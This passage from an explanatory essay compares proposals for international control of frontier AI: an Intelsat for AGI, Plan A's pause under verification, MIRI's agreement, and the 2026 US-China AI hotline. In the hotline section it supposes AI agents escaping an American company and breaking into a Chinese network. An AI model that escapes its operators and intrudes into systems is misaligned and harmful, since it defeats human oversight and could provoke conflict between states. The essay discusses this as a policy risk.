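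The voting rules would determine how far other members could check the United States. With 52% of the vote, the United States could decide every question by simple majority. If important decisions needed two-thirds, it would have to persuade partners holding about another 15%. An American president might therefore favor a simple majority and resist the two-thirds rule. An Intelsat for AGI would ease rivalry among allies, but China would be outside it, and the members couldn't ban training there without China's agreement.

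### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's proposal starts with the United States and China. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a scenario in which the two governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, the plan has four main steps:

1. Each country declares its computing infrastructure.
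2. The whole world temporarily stops training new models, while existing ones keep serving customers.
3. After long negotiations, training resumes under "Total Research Transparency". Frontier companies publish their algorithms, but not their model weights, so each country can see what the other is doing and object.
4. Researchers use the extra time, and the help of better models, to work out how to align AI before handing it any control.

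Under Plan A, each country would regulate its own companies, with no world regulator, and every country with a major AI programme or a part in the chip supply chain would eventually join. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* reports that about 99% of the relevant computing power sits in data centres large enough to declare. Monitoring hardware would initially cost a few billion dollars and add 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre. Auditors from the rival country would inspect the sites, and other auditors would track new chips from the factory. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the United States could then be confident that it had accounted for at least 98.5% of China's chips.

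A secret project could use the other 1.5% of research computing power. The formula that Tadepalli applied to Anthropic gives such a project 15% of normal speed (0.015^0.45) if China could somehow keep its whole research staff working in secret. Over ten years, it would make about a year and a half of normal progress. If AI agents did the research on the same chips, it would make less than two months of progress over the same period. This helps explain why the AI Futures Project prefers slow, open progress to a permanent halt, under which a secret project would eventually overtake everyone. The public projects keep moving under Plan A, although the secret one could read their published research.

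The hardest problem is that if the agreement collapsed, countries could race using all the huge data centres they had built for safety research. Plan A proposes "Mutually Assured Compute Destruction", in which America would build its new data centres in Mongolia and China would build its own in Canada. Either country could quickly move to seize the other's centres, and the owner would destroy its chips rather than lose them.

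*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A has no procedure for settling disputes before anyone destroys anything, and compares this to "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". The objection is strong, because if two serious disputes arose each year and each had only a 2% chance of ending in destruction, the chance of at least one doing so within ten years would be 33%. Plan A would need arbitration and small penalties that the countries could use first.

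Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that monitoring can show that a country has broken its promise, but can't give the country a reason to keep it when the balance of power shifts. Friedman adds that many of the essential monitoring systems don't exist yet. Astral Codex Ten expects them to take one or two years to build. At the pace METR measured, models' time horizons would grow tenfold to a hundredfold in that time.

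A stricter proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute centres on the same two countries. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would halt dangerous capability research until it could proceed safely, while letting people keep using today's AI.

| Design | Members | Powers | Verification | Trigger |
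|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency like the IAEA | Any country, ideally including China | Inspects and reports, but can't punish | Inspectors check declared chips and data centres | Missing chips or a forbidden training run |
| MAGIC | Countries that sign | Sole right to develop advanced AI | Not worked out | Any training above the global computing limit |
| Intelsat for AGI | A few democracies at first | Monopoly on frontier training among members | Shared control of chips and weights | Members agree to found it |
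| Plan A | The United States and China, then others | Each country regulates its own companies | Rival auditors, monitored data centres and published research | The two governments agree to pause |
| Scher and colleagues' agreement | A coalition led by the United States and China | Limits on training and dangerous research | A central part, because the parties don't trust each other | Governments sign it |

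The last four begin when governments agree, not when somebody measures a dangerous capability, and the first row's trigger applies only once an agency exists. Two countries could fix this by promising in advance to start talks, or a short joint halt, if a test they had designed together gave a certain result.

### A hotline and a sentence about humans

Diplomacy in 2026 produced much less than any of these designs. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reported that Presidents Trump and Xi agreed at a September summit in Washington to hold a regular AI dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the two governments described the agreement in nearly the same way, except that the White House called the subject "super intelligence" and the Chinese government called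 it AI.

The channel could be useful if AI agents escaped from an American company and broke into a Chinese network. Chinese officials might mistake this for an attack by the US government, and a quick warning could stop them from retaliating. But a government could also use an "escaped agents" story to cover espionage, so the warning would need supporting evidence. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The two countries could adopt criteria like the eight that Gomez and Machado tested, so officials wouldn't have to decide during an emergency whether an incident was serious enough to report.

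Trump ruled out closer cooperation almost at once. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said on 26 September, adding that he and Xi hadn't spent much time on AI (*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026)). Three days later he said that governing AI together with Xi would hurt American companies. The objection is reasonable when applied to publishing all research, as Plan A would require, but weak when applied to sharing methods for testing models, which need not reveal how anyone built them. The United States is also in the best position to bargain while it leads, because China would have less reason to accept limits if that lead shrank.

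Trump's own Treasury Secretary, Bessent, sounded more open, saying on 10 November that the US and China expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi said that AI must always remain under human control (Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026)). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported Bessent's statement that the presidents had agreed no major military operation should begin without a human being involved. Nobody announced a way to check this, and a human who approves a machine's recommendation in two seconds would arguably satisfy the agreement.

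In the same week, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. The restrictions may protect the American lead, but they also give Beijing more reason to see talk of safety as an attempt to contain China. The two presidents were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

In a speech on 30 November, published by Downing Street as *We need to draw a line in the sand*, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He plans to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. Independent checks would be the most valuable part, because neither the hotline nor the Shenzhen agreement includes any. They will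 also be the hardest to get, since the G20 works by consensus and cannot enforce what it agrees. A compact that both the United States and China would sign might add little to what their presidents have already said.
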